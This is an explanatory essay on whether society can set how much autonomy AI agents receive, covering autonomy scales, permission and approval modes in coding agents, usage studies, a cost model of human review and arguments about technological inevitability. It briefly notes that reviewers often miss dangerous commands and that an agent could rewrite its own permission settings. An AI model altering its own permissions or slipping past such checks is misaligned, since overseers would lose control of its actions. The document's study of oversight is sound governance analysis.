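# Can society decide how much autonomy AI systems get as the technology advances?

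## What does it mean to grant autonomy to an AI system?

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as browsing websites, running code, editing files or sending messages. Its autonomy is the extent to which it operates without its user or another overseer being involved. AI agents spread quickly in the mid-2020s. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that 24 had appeared or gained major new agent features in 2024 and 2025.

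Some writers hold that AI systems will become more autonomous whatever anyone prefers. Others hold that designers, buyers, legislators and states decide how much autonomy the systems get, and can grant less than the systems could handle. They disagree partly about facts and partly about words, since "autonomy" has at least two meanings and "can" has three.

### Agents, capability, agency and autonomy

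Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace loose usage of the term to the 1970s and find that it persists at leading companies. OpenAI's definition stresses accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use what definitions have in common, defining an agent as a compound software system that contains at least one AI model and acts within an environment. It acts through tools, which are pieces of software such as a web browser or a command line. Staufer and colleagues used a stricter definition for their index, requiring an agent to manage at least three tool calls on its own, change things rather than only read them, and work from a high-level request without step-by-step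 instructions.

Capability is what a system can do, and testers usually measure it by success on set tasks. What a system does in practice may fall well short of that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent Claude Code, compares the two. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, succeeding half the time. In real sessions, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because METR's figure is the time a human would need for the task, while the other is the time the agent ran.

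Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Feng and colleagues define "intention" loosely, as any impetus for action, so that the word can cover software. An AI agent's agency then depends largely on its tools. They imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its agency is low because it can do almost nothing, but its autonomy is high if it runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large numbers of calculations with nobody watching. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. An overseer can therefore limit the two separately, reducing agency by removing tools and autonomy by making the agent ask for feedback.

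Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. A medical agent that checks every step with a chatbot agent would therefore count as having low autonomy even if no person ever saw the exchange. For humans to have control, the overseer at the end of the chain has to be a person or an institution that people run.

A grant of autonomy is a decision by a developer, deployer, user or public authority to let a system act without approval within stated limits. These limits are often more specific than a general level of autonomy. For example, PegasusAI Studio is a platform on which agents help scientists run computing workflows. In the version that *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) documents, an agent may edit files in the user's project directories without asking, but it must ask before it writes anywhere else in the home directory, because an unprompted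 write there could alter the agent's own permission settings. It must also ask before it submits any workflow. Programmers seem to want this sort of arrangement. The survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents whose autonomy adapts to the user, found that the same programmer may want strict oversight of some files and actions and much lighter oversight of others. Developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) were asked what would make them grant a coding agent more autonomy. Reliability was the most common answer (66% of responses), but 59% of responses raised at least one of three other conditions: that the agent be bounded, observable or reversible. One respondent wanted to "decide exactly what the agent can access, modify, delete, or deploy" without supervising every action.

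### Running unsupervised and choosing one's own ends

In moral philosophy, autonomy is a more demanding idea. An autonomous being governs itself, which means that it chooses its own ends, or can at least examine the ends it has and reject some of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, recall a tradition associated with Harry Frankfurt in which this reflection distinguishes one kind of agency from another. A dog eats when it is hungry, while a person can ask why she eats under stress and adopt a policy about it. For AI agents, they use a less demanding definition of autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction or control. They score the ability to generate one's own goals on a separate scale, for goal complexity, where it appears only at the highest level.

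Computer scientists have argued over whether the thin sense is enough. In *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (1999), Huber objected to earlier definitions that counted a program as autonomous if it had motivations, or several goals to choose among, even if an outside party dominated all its goals. Huber proposed instead to count the layers of reasoning and representation between outside influences and an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and plans. A score of zero means that outsiders can change these directly. An infinite score means that nothing outside can affect the agent, which Huber wrote would probably indicate "a completely sociopathic agent". On this measure, an agent that adopts its user's instructions without examining them scores near the bottom, even if it then works for a week without contact.

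A system can have operational autonomy without philosophical autonomy. Operational autonomy depends on who must be present, who must approve and who may intervene, while philosophical autonomy depends on where the goals come from. The calculator agent runs alone but pursues only goals that others set. A prisoner may need permission for every movement and still choose her own values. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, doubt that AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense, because they are not known to have the beliefs and desires that philosophers use to explain intentional action. Staufer and colleagues likewise specify that by autonomy they mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. People can decide whether a system may send an email without approval before they settle whether a machine can have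 a will.

The two senses of autonomy overlap when instructions are vague. An agent told to "make money", which Staufer and colleagues give as an example of a high-level objective, has to choose its own intermediate goals, and it chooses more of them the longer it runs without human contact. These goals still serve someone else's end, but an agent with broad autonomy and a vague instruction has considerable choice about what to aim for along the way.

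### What the scales measure

Several groups have tried to put autonomy on a scale. An older scale comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, where Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out ten levels of automation in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. From level 7 it acts first, and the levels differ in what the person learns afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The three researchers also separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level.

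SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5 by what the driver still has to do. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise it, a level 2 car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged; a level 3 car handles everything under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over; a level 4 car needs no driver under those conditions, and a level 5 car never needs one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted these levels into a scale for AI agents in general, based on the range of tasks a system can perform and the oversight that remains. At A.1 the system performs a single automated task, at A.2 a range of tasks, at A.3 most tasks with human input on critical points, at A.4 all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5 all tasks without oversight.

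Feng and colleagues ask instead what role the user has. They hold the model, the tools and the computer constant, and take one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, through five roles:

- As an operator, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand.
- As a collaborator, the user edits a shared plan, divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
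- As a consultant, the user comments on the agent's plan and its findings but can no longer take direct control.
- As an approver, the user supplies a password or confirms the format of the report, and otherwise hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures how far the model controls the flow of the program, leaving aside the user's role. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between two paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it picks which function to call and with what inputs. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what step comes next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

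Lassiter and Bent list further schemes, including one from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The middle levels of the OECD scheme use two common terms. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and proceeds only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person steps in to stop it. Neither arrangement by itself ensures meaningful human control, which requires the person to understand the situation, be able to change the outcome and be answerable for it.

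Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent reads the project, plans the fix, writes new code, runs it and tests the result. In one setting, it shows the user every edit and command and waits for approval. In another, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. On a plain reading of the scales, the placements are roughly as follows.

| Scale | What it measures | User approves each action | Automated check replaces approval |
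|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Who decides and acts, and what the person learns | 5 of 10 | About 7 of 10 |
| SAE driving levels (by analogy) | Whether a driver must watch or stand ready | About 2, on a scale of 0 to 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Unclear: features of 1, 3 and 4 | 3 or 4 of 5 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of program flow | Top level | Top level |
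| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Range of tasks and remaining oversight | A.2 or A.3 | About A.4 |

The scales differ most on the approval prompt. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, it makes almost no difference, because the agent still writes and runs new code. However, their prose definition of full autonomy adds the words "beyond predefined constraints", so a strict approval rule might lower the agent by one level. On Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's scale, the prompt separates the middle levels from the upper ones. A regulator who used the program-flow table to ban "fully autonomous" agents could end up banning the ordinary coding assistant, even with approval prompts, whereas a ban based on the user's role would not cover it.

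The approval setting doesn't fit neatly into Feng and colleagues' scale. At their lowest level, the agent executes nothing until the user approves, but the user also does the long-term planning, which the coding agent does for itself. The word "approver" suggests level 4, but there the user signs off only on consequential actions. Translating between scales is also hard. Staufer and colleagues equate A.3 with the collaborator level, though "input on critical determinations" would describe an approver about as well. They also find that one product can span most of a scale. A single ChatGPT interface ranges from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4.

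The choice of scale can bias the argument about whether greater autonomy is inevitable. A system can reach A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale only if it can do all the tasks in question, however little anyone watches it, so the scale partly measures capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user, which makes autonomy a design decision by definition. Neither definition is evidence about how agents will develop. The measurement Feng and colleagues propose also fails to separate design from capability. They would run an agent alone and then add human help, step by step, until it passes a test. An agent that needs a consultant to pass may need one because its developers told it to consult, or because it is not capable enough to finish by itself.

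### Who does the granting

The developer decides what an agent can do unasked and which setting new users start with. When Anthropic published its study in February 2026, Claude Code by default required the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a notice of 7 August, announced that an automated check would replace user approval by default on most plans. An update in October extended the change to most of the company's Claude apps. The developers of *PegasusAI Studio* kept approval as their default and have not moved any class of action to the setting they call autopilot. Deployment means putting a system to use, including inside the company that built it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the change, the programmer Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told him almost everyone there uses auto mode.

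Organisations that deploy an agent can set its autonomy only within the limits its developer built. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an employer can disable auto mode for its staff, as well as a more permissive mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that an organisation's or project's settings override an individual's when they conflict. At this level, it can be unclear who is responsible for what an agent does. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents as joint products of a platform and its customer, neither of which can see everything the other contributed. HubSpot's agent builder, for instance, requires approval of actions by default, but agents triggered by a change in the data can run in the background without it.

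Users then decide how much of the remaining autonomy to grant. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users tend to move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop). Experience may not be the cause of this shift, since people who dislike delegating may stop using the product before their 750th session.

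A legislature can bind all of these parties at once by requiring that a person make or review certain kinds of decisions. Public authorities could also certify agents. Feng and colleagues propose certificates, issued by a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A certificate would lapse if the tools or the environment changed. States also buy and use these systems, most consequentially as weapons. Because no legislature has authority over states, they can limit one another only by agreement.

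This ordering does not fully hold for open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run and modify such a model, so the developer's limits bind only those who choose to keep them.

### Three senses of "can"

In its weakest form, the claim that society can shape how much autonomy AI systems get may mean only that it is technically possible to give a system less autonomy and still have it do useful work. Claude Code with manual approval meets this condition, as does an agent that may write only to its project folder. The claim would fail for a task that moves too fast for any person to follow, or for a system that can rewrite its own permissions, a possibility *PegasusAI Studio* is designed to guard against.

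It may also mean that someone has both the power and the motive to choose a lower level of autonomy, though often no one person has both. A developer has the power, but may earn more from an agent that works for longer stretches. A bystander whose data the agent could leak has a motive to lower the setting but can't change it. An administrator who can switch off auto mode may have both, but only for one organisation.

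In the most demanding sense, deciding how much autonomy AI systems get means making a choice that lasts under pressure from competitors, rival states, users who tire of approving actions, and better models that make old limits seem too cautious. Claude Code defaulted to manual approval in February 2026, but by August its developer, Anthropic, had announced a replacement. One reason Anthropic gave was that the automated check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its tests, and users can still choose another mode, so the change was not simply a loss of caution. Still, one company changed the default within half a year without needing any outside body to agree.

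A choice about how much autonomy to give an AI system can last only if someone makes it, and someone can make it only if that level of autonomy is possible. But a level being possible doesn't mean anyone will choose it, and choosing it doesn't mean the choice will last. Someone who believes that autonomy must rise can accept that every approval prompt now in use works as intended and still expect competition to remove them. An engineer who builds a highly capable agent that waits for permission has refuted only the claim that such an agent could not be built.

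## Can autonomy be set separately from capability?

Claude Code is a highly capable agent, but it can run with little autonomy by waiting for permission before every action. This is an example of separability, the claim that a developer can choose a system's autonomy independently of its capability. Feng and colleagues defend this claim against the view that autonomy inevitably grows with capability. They accept that capability influences autonomy, but argue that a developer can still choose how much autonomy to give a system when its capabilities and surroundings are fixed.

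Feng and colleagues use one agent and one request in the example described earlier so that capability stays the same. If they compared a weak agent that asks often with a strong agent that asks rarely, the difference could come from capability. The agent can operate a graphical interface about as well as OpenAI's computer-using agent, and it can also browse the web, run code and write documents.

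### One request at five levels

The request about generative AI and the American economy requires some data analysis. Who makes the decisions about that analysis changes as the user's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

As operator, the user finds the datasets, downloads them and opens a code editor, and the agent suggests completions as the user types. The agent doesn't plan the project, though it might be able to. As collaborator, the user edits a plan the agent has drafted, giving the agent the reading and summarising but keeping the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it.

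When the user is a consultant, the agent proposes to review the literature, write research questions and then look for data. The user asks to see the questions before the agent looks for data, and the agent drops that step from its plan. When the user is an approver, they see the plan, but the agent doesn't wait for their comments. It picks the datasets itself and contacts the user only when an analysis tool requires an access key. If the user has no key, it reworks the analysis to avoid the tool. When the user is an observer, the agent downloads data from government agencies and earlier economics papers, writes the code, draws the charts and rewrites the report several times.

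The model is the same throughout. The developer has changed ordinary parts of the software's design, namely where it stops and what the user can do when it stops, such as editing a plan, sending a comment or pressing a button.

Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent of modest ability can have high autonomy. The background calculator, for example, acts alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They deny that more autonomy always makes an agent better. Someone practising a language learns little from an agent that translates everything, so a developer may want a capable agent to leave some of the work undone. But if the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's interventions could make the result worse. This is one of the few reasons they give for building an agent that accepts no input.

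### Who gets to choose the setting

The argument shows that lower settings are possible. Feng and colleagues only sketched their five agents, but working software supports the point. The coding agents in *PegasusAI Studio* have an "assist" setting below the default approval setting, where they only answer questions and propose changes for the user to apply. Even under the default, agents can read logs and documentation without asking permission, so they can diagnose a fault quickly without gaining more power to change things. The platform's developers set these limits without altering the models.

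Being able to set autonomy separately from capability doesn't guarantee that anyone will choose a low setting, or that society will make the choice. Feng and colleagues write mainly for developers, and developers make the choices in their example. An outside body would need an additional mechanism to influence those choices, such as the autonomy certificates Feng and colleagues propose.

Users may have less choice than the five levels suggest. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems that let users set an agent's permissions, then compares them with five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, an AI-based guardrail that users could not always control. A user might want an agent that can spend up to $50 and write only to colleagues. Such an agent is technically possible, but a user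 who can't find that setting has to either accept the constant requests or trust the guardrail. Few of the research systems let users edit or withdraw a permission after granting it.

A permission setting also doesn't fully determine how much autonomy an agent has in use. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), researchers interviewed and then surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they give AI agents. How closely people monitored an agent varied with how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. Two programmers with identical settings may therefore grant different amounts of autonomy, and the same programmer may grant more or less at different times of day.

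The model's own behaviour also affects how much autonomy it has in practice. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is partly a design choice, because Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, although the company cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. It concludes that the model, the user and the product together produce the autonomy seen in practice. This complicates Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a level the developer sets, but it does not undermine the claim that autonomy can be set separately from capability, because the developer controls the training and the product and has some influence over the user through both.

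### Capability as a ceiling

One objection is that capability limits how much autonomy is useful, so people can choose only among levels below that limit. If an agent loses track of its task after ten steps, a developer can remove every approval prompt, but the agent will still fail at the eleventh step.

There is good evidence that a cap of this kind shaped early agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, focusing on 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. They found that 68% of these systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Practitioners called reliability their biggest challenge, and teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep their systems controllable. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), an evaluation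 of leading models on realistic tasks, documents weaknesses that help explain these limits on autonomy, since the models were not yet reliable enough to run for long on their own.

The objection is correct that capability puts a ceiling on autonomy, but people can still choose any level up to that ceiling. However, if teams stop their agents at ten steps only because the eleventh tends to go wrong, a defender of social choice can infer little from their caution about what they will do with better models. Many of the interviewed teams were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. The 68% figure is for 2025, and a current survey might find something different.

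Some of Pan and colleagues' findings do not depend on models being weak. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background while people did something else. Such systems can pause for a human answer without ruining the product, unlike a voice agent that has to keep up with a conversation. Several teams launched inside their own organisations first, where mistakes did less harm and people were on hand to notice them. Some teams also found that a newer model broke workflows they had built around an older one, and one team kept running the old model alongside the new one. So the maximum useful autonomy in a particular workplace may rise more slowly than benchmark scores.

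Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They recommend treating the results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment rather than reading the percentages as industry-wide estimates.

### Capability tests that pass for autonomy tests

To find out whether autonomy rises with capability, researchers have to measure the two separately, but Lassiter and Bent found in their survey that most autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks. For example, if a test records the longest task an agent can finish alone, a more capable model will score higher even if every customer sets the agent to stop after each command. "Autonomy" measured this way will rise with capability because the two scores measure nearly the same thing.

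Confusing autonomy with capability can also make a design choice look like a lack of ability. Feng and colleagues point to the safety frameworks in which AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Some of these thresholds depend on whether a system can carry out a task autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. An agent at the observer level might meet such a threshold, while an agent at the approver level does not because it stops for the user's approval. The second agent looks safer, but the risks are similar if its user can complete the task with one click.

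In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed levels of artificial general intelligence along with levels of autonomy that run from AI as a tool to AI as an agent. Readers disagree about how the two are related. Lassiter and Bent describe them as rising together, with more autonomy becoming available as capability progresses, while Anthropic cites the same work as treating autonomy as a separable choice about deployment. Both descriptions can be right if capability makes a level of autonomy available but nobody has to use it.

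Feng and colleagues' own test, which adds human help until an agent passes, still estimates how much autonomy the agent can sustain. Finding out how much autonomy it has been granted requires looking at how people use it, and outsiders have few records of that use. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of 30 agents. The index also can't show how autonomy is distributed across AI products, because it includes only agents at the collaborator level or above.

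The objection is therefore right about much of the data, but it weakens the arguments on both sides. Benchmark trends can't show either that autonomy will stay below capability or that rising capability is increasing autonomy.

### When review stops paying

The most serious objection is that people could keep a system's autonomy low but will stop paying to do so as the system improves. A better system makes fewer mistakes, so each check finds less, and at some point checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

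A simple model shows how this could happen. The figures in it are illustrative and come from no dataset. Reviewing an action pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review.

Suppose an agent gets 5% of its actions wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, each uncaught error costs the firm $500, and each review costs $5. Review then prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 of losses per action, well above its $5 cost. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.5%, the same review prevents only $2 of losses per action, and a firm that watches its costs will drop it. Review breaks even at an error rate of 1.25%, which is $5 divided by 0.8 × $500.

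Next, suppose a new liability rule makes the firm pay for harm that used to fall on other people, so each error costs it $2,000. At the 0.5% error rate, review now prevents $8 of losses, so the law has made review worth buying again after better capability had made it not worth buying. The break-even error rate has fallen to about 0.3%.

Liability matters here because whoever decides whether to review counts only the losses they bear themselves. Suppose that in the original case, with the 5% error rate, $400 of each $500 loss fell on customers. Review would still cost $5 and prevent $20 of harm, but only $4 of that harm would fall on the firm, so the firm would skip the review. The law could also require review regardless of the calculation.

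The assumed 80% may be much too high. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a study of 1,053 paid testers in coding sessions. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of its original text, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so professionals protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic was also defending a decision to drop manual approval as the default. Most of the model's results depend on whether approval this superficial counts as human control.

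| Error rate | Share caught | Loss per error | Loss prevented per review | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | $500 | $20.00 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 80% | $500 | $2.00 | No |
| 0.5% | 80% | $2,000 | $8.00 | Yes |
| 5% | 13.6% | $500 | $3.40 | No |
| 0.5% | 13.6% | $2,000 | $1.36 | No |

With reviewers this inattentive, review costs more than it saves, even for the error-prone agent. For the better agent, that remains true even if the liability quadruples, and the loss per error would have to reach about $7,350 for review to pay for itself. If a legislature relied on liability alone, firms might accept the occasional payout or look for a better way to check the agents' work.

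One better way is to review less often. If each action has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, a batch of ten actions has about a 4.9% chance of containing at least one error. A single $5 review of the whole batch would prevent nearly $20 of losses on average, provided the reviewer still had an 80% chance of catching the problem and could still undo it. So as systems improve, it may make sense to review larger pieces of work well before it makes sense to stop reviewing. Claude Code's users already treat large and small decisions differently. According to Anthropic, they approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections will be changes of mind rather than caught errors, but they still show users exercising control.

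Reviewing a batch of actions afterwards can't undo an irreversible one. Such actions may be rare, though. Anthropic estimated in its February study that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls by customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At $5 a review, checking only those would cost $40 per thousand actions, compared with $5,000 for checking everything. But it is hard to know in advance which actions to check. Anthropic used Claude to classify them after the fact, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise a consequential action before taking it.

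The model assumes that the loss per error stays constant as the error rate falls. This may also be wrong, because people give better agents more important work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses the prices of freelance jobs to estimate that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Task value is only a rough guide to the loss from an error, but if that loss grew at the same rate, it would offset little of a tenfold fall in errors. At the 0.5% error rate, the loss per error has to rise from $500 to $1,250 before review pays for itself.

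The cost of review also differs between fields. A programmer can run code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and in some fields as much expertise as producing it. Review costs more there, but a missed error may too. The economic argument therefore predicts that autonomy will rise where errors cost little or reviewers catch few of them, unless someone changes the costs or requires review. It does not imply that all agents must move toward the same level of autonomy.

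### How much autonomy people grant in practice

Anthropic's February study is the natural place to look for a gap between what models can do and what people let them do. Its researchers analysed millions of interactions from two sources. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but people use that product mostly for software. The data from the company's public interface for developers covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could see only one tool call at a time. Claude classified much of the data, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying conversations to check its classifications.

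The typical Claude Code turn stayed short, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that capability was not the only cause. It suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and trying more ambitious tasks. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise.

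If the overhang is real, it is good evidence that autonomy can be set separately from capability, because it would mean that AI systems operate with less autonomy than their capabilities allow. The evidence for its size is weaker. Anthropic supports it partly with the rough METR comparison described earlier, but METR's estimate is for tasks on which the model succeeds only half the time, and few people would leave an agent alone with important work at that success rate. Part of the apparent overhang may just be ordinary caution about unreliable software.

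Turn length is also a poor measure of autonomy. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If producing output took up all of a 45-minute turn, fast mode would cut the turn to 18 minutes, but the agent would be just as unsupervised as before. And even if capability were the main cause, we would expect a smooth trend, provided users took a few weeks to discover what each new model could do.

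Anthropic's data from its own staff fit the view that capability and autonomy rise together. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These employees build the product, so they may trust it sooner than other users do.

Anthropic adds two cautions to its finding that experienced users use automatic approval more often and also interrupt more. Manual approval was the default, so part of the shift could be users changing a setting they had never wanted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data from customers' agents are less reassuring, with a human apparently involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps individually is impractical. Both figures are probably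 too high, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The June study, on the value of coding sessions, looks more closely at what people delegate, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, compared with about eight when users kept control of the execution and about 16 when Claude took control of the planning.

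This study also comes close to testing whether autonomy varies when capability is held fixed. Sessions had about five actions per prompt when the classifier rated the user a novice at the task, and about 12 when it rated the user an expert. The difference was much smaller but remained when the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up a five-point expertise scale then went with about 9% more actions. So people using similar models for similar work still let the models do different amounts between instructions. The study can't show that expertise caused the difference. It also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so it misses the cases where autonomy is likely to be highest.

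Many users gave Claude Code more autonomy before Anthropic did so by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check in March as an optional preview and described it as a safer alternative to skipping permissions altogether. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing at least some shell commands to run without a prompt, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Auto mode became generally available in July and the default in August.

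## Does technology follow a course society cannot change?

Each person who gave Claude Code more autonomy before Anthropic did could have chosen otherwise, but their choices may hardly have mattered if people will build and adopt such a useful technology regardless of what any one of them prefers. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent case for this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They would benefit if talented engineers believed their argument, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to reject it.

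The argument concerns AI agents that replace workers entirely, and it rests on three premises:

1. Technologies appear soon after their prerequisites exist, in roughly the same order, whatever people choose.
2. Societies cannot withhold a technology that offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else can supply.
3. Autonomous agents have such an advantage over tools that only assist people.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that people will inevitably create autonomous agents. Past bans and restrictions are the evidence for judging whether societies can withhold a useful technology, and the advantage of autonomous agents depends on how firms and states compete. The claim that technologies appear once their prerequisites exist is about invention in general, and historians and sociologists debated it long before anyone built an AI agent.

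### Inventing the same thing at the same time

Inventions build on one another. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could make a telescope, and to generate electricity before they could light a house with it. Barnett and colleagues call the resulting order a "tech tree", a term from strategy games, and claim that people discover it rather than design it.

Part of their evidence is that separate inventors often invent the same thing at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office with almost identical designs for a telephone. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and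 Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought that scientific discoveries were normally made by several people independently, and that the ones made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

These inventors worked independently, but they had a lot in common. Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry, and both lived in industrial economies where a cheap way of making aluminium would sell. Their success suggests that in such a world somebody was likely to find the process at about that time. A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how much individual choices matter in this situation. Suppose 20 teams are working on a problem, and each has a 5% chance of solving it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them succeeds within a year is

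1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

so the average wait is about 1.6 years. If one team quits on principle, the average wait grows by about 17 days. Barnett and colleagues seem to have a situation like this in mind when they write that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. But if a law or a loss of funding leaves only two teams at work, the chance falls to just under 10% a year and the average wait rises to about ten years. Simultaneous invention is a sign that many people were trying, and how many people try depends partly on what a society funds, rewards and permits.

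Barnett and colleagues also give an example from AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Drago points to the decisions behind this progress. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have earned the company more. Donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes that choices like these brought general intelligence decades closer. He also has a commercial interest in the debate through his company, Workshop Labs, which is building models meant to serve individual users.

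In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe gave a reason to doubt that the dates could have moved so far. Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on whether people control technological change and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He said researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, well before they had enough cheap computing power to use it much. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could try things out, so someone would probably have found a missing idea before long. This supports Barnett and colleagues' premise better than the two-year gap before GPT-4 does, but it applies best to ideas that are cheap to test. Only a few organisations could pay for a training run on the scale of GPT-4, so a handful of refusals might have delayed it considerably.

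Drago also finds it odd that people who think automation is inevitable need to recruit for it. He compares them to Marx, who thought history guaranteed a revolution but still wrote a pamphlet to start one. But people can consistently believe that something will happen anyway and want it sooner, and Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten automation. If hiring engineers can bring full automation forward, though, other decisions can delay it, which is a problem for their argument. A 20-year delay would cover half of someone's working life, even if it might look trivial in a history of civilisation.

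### Wheels without carts

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that evolution would take a radically different path if it started again from an early point. The economist Matt Clancy asks on his blog whether the same is true of technology. The Americas before European contact come close to a rerun of technological history.

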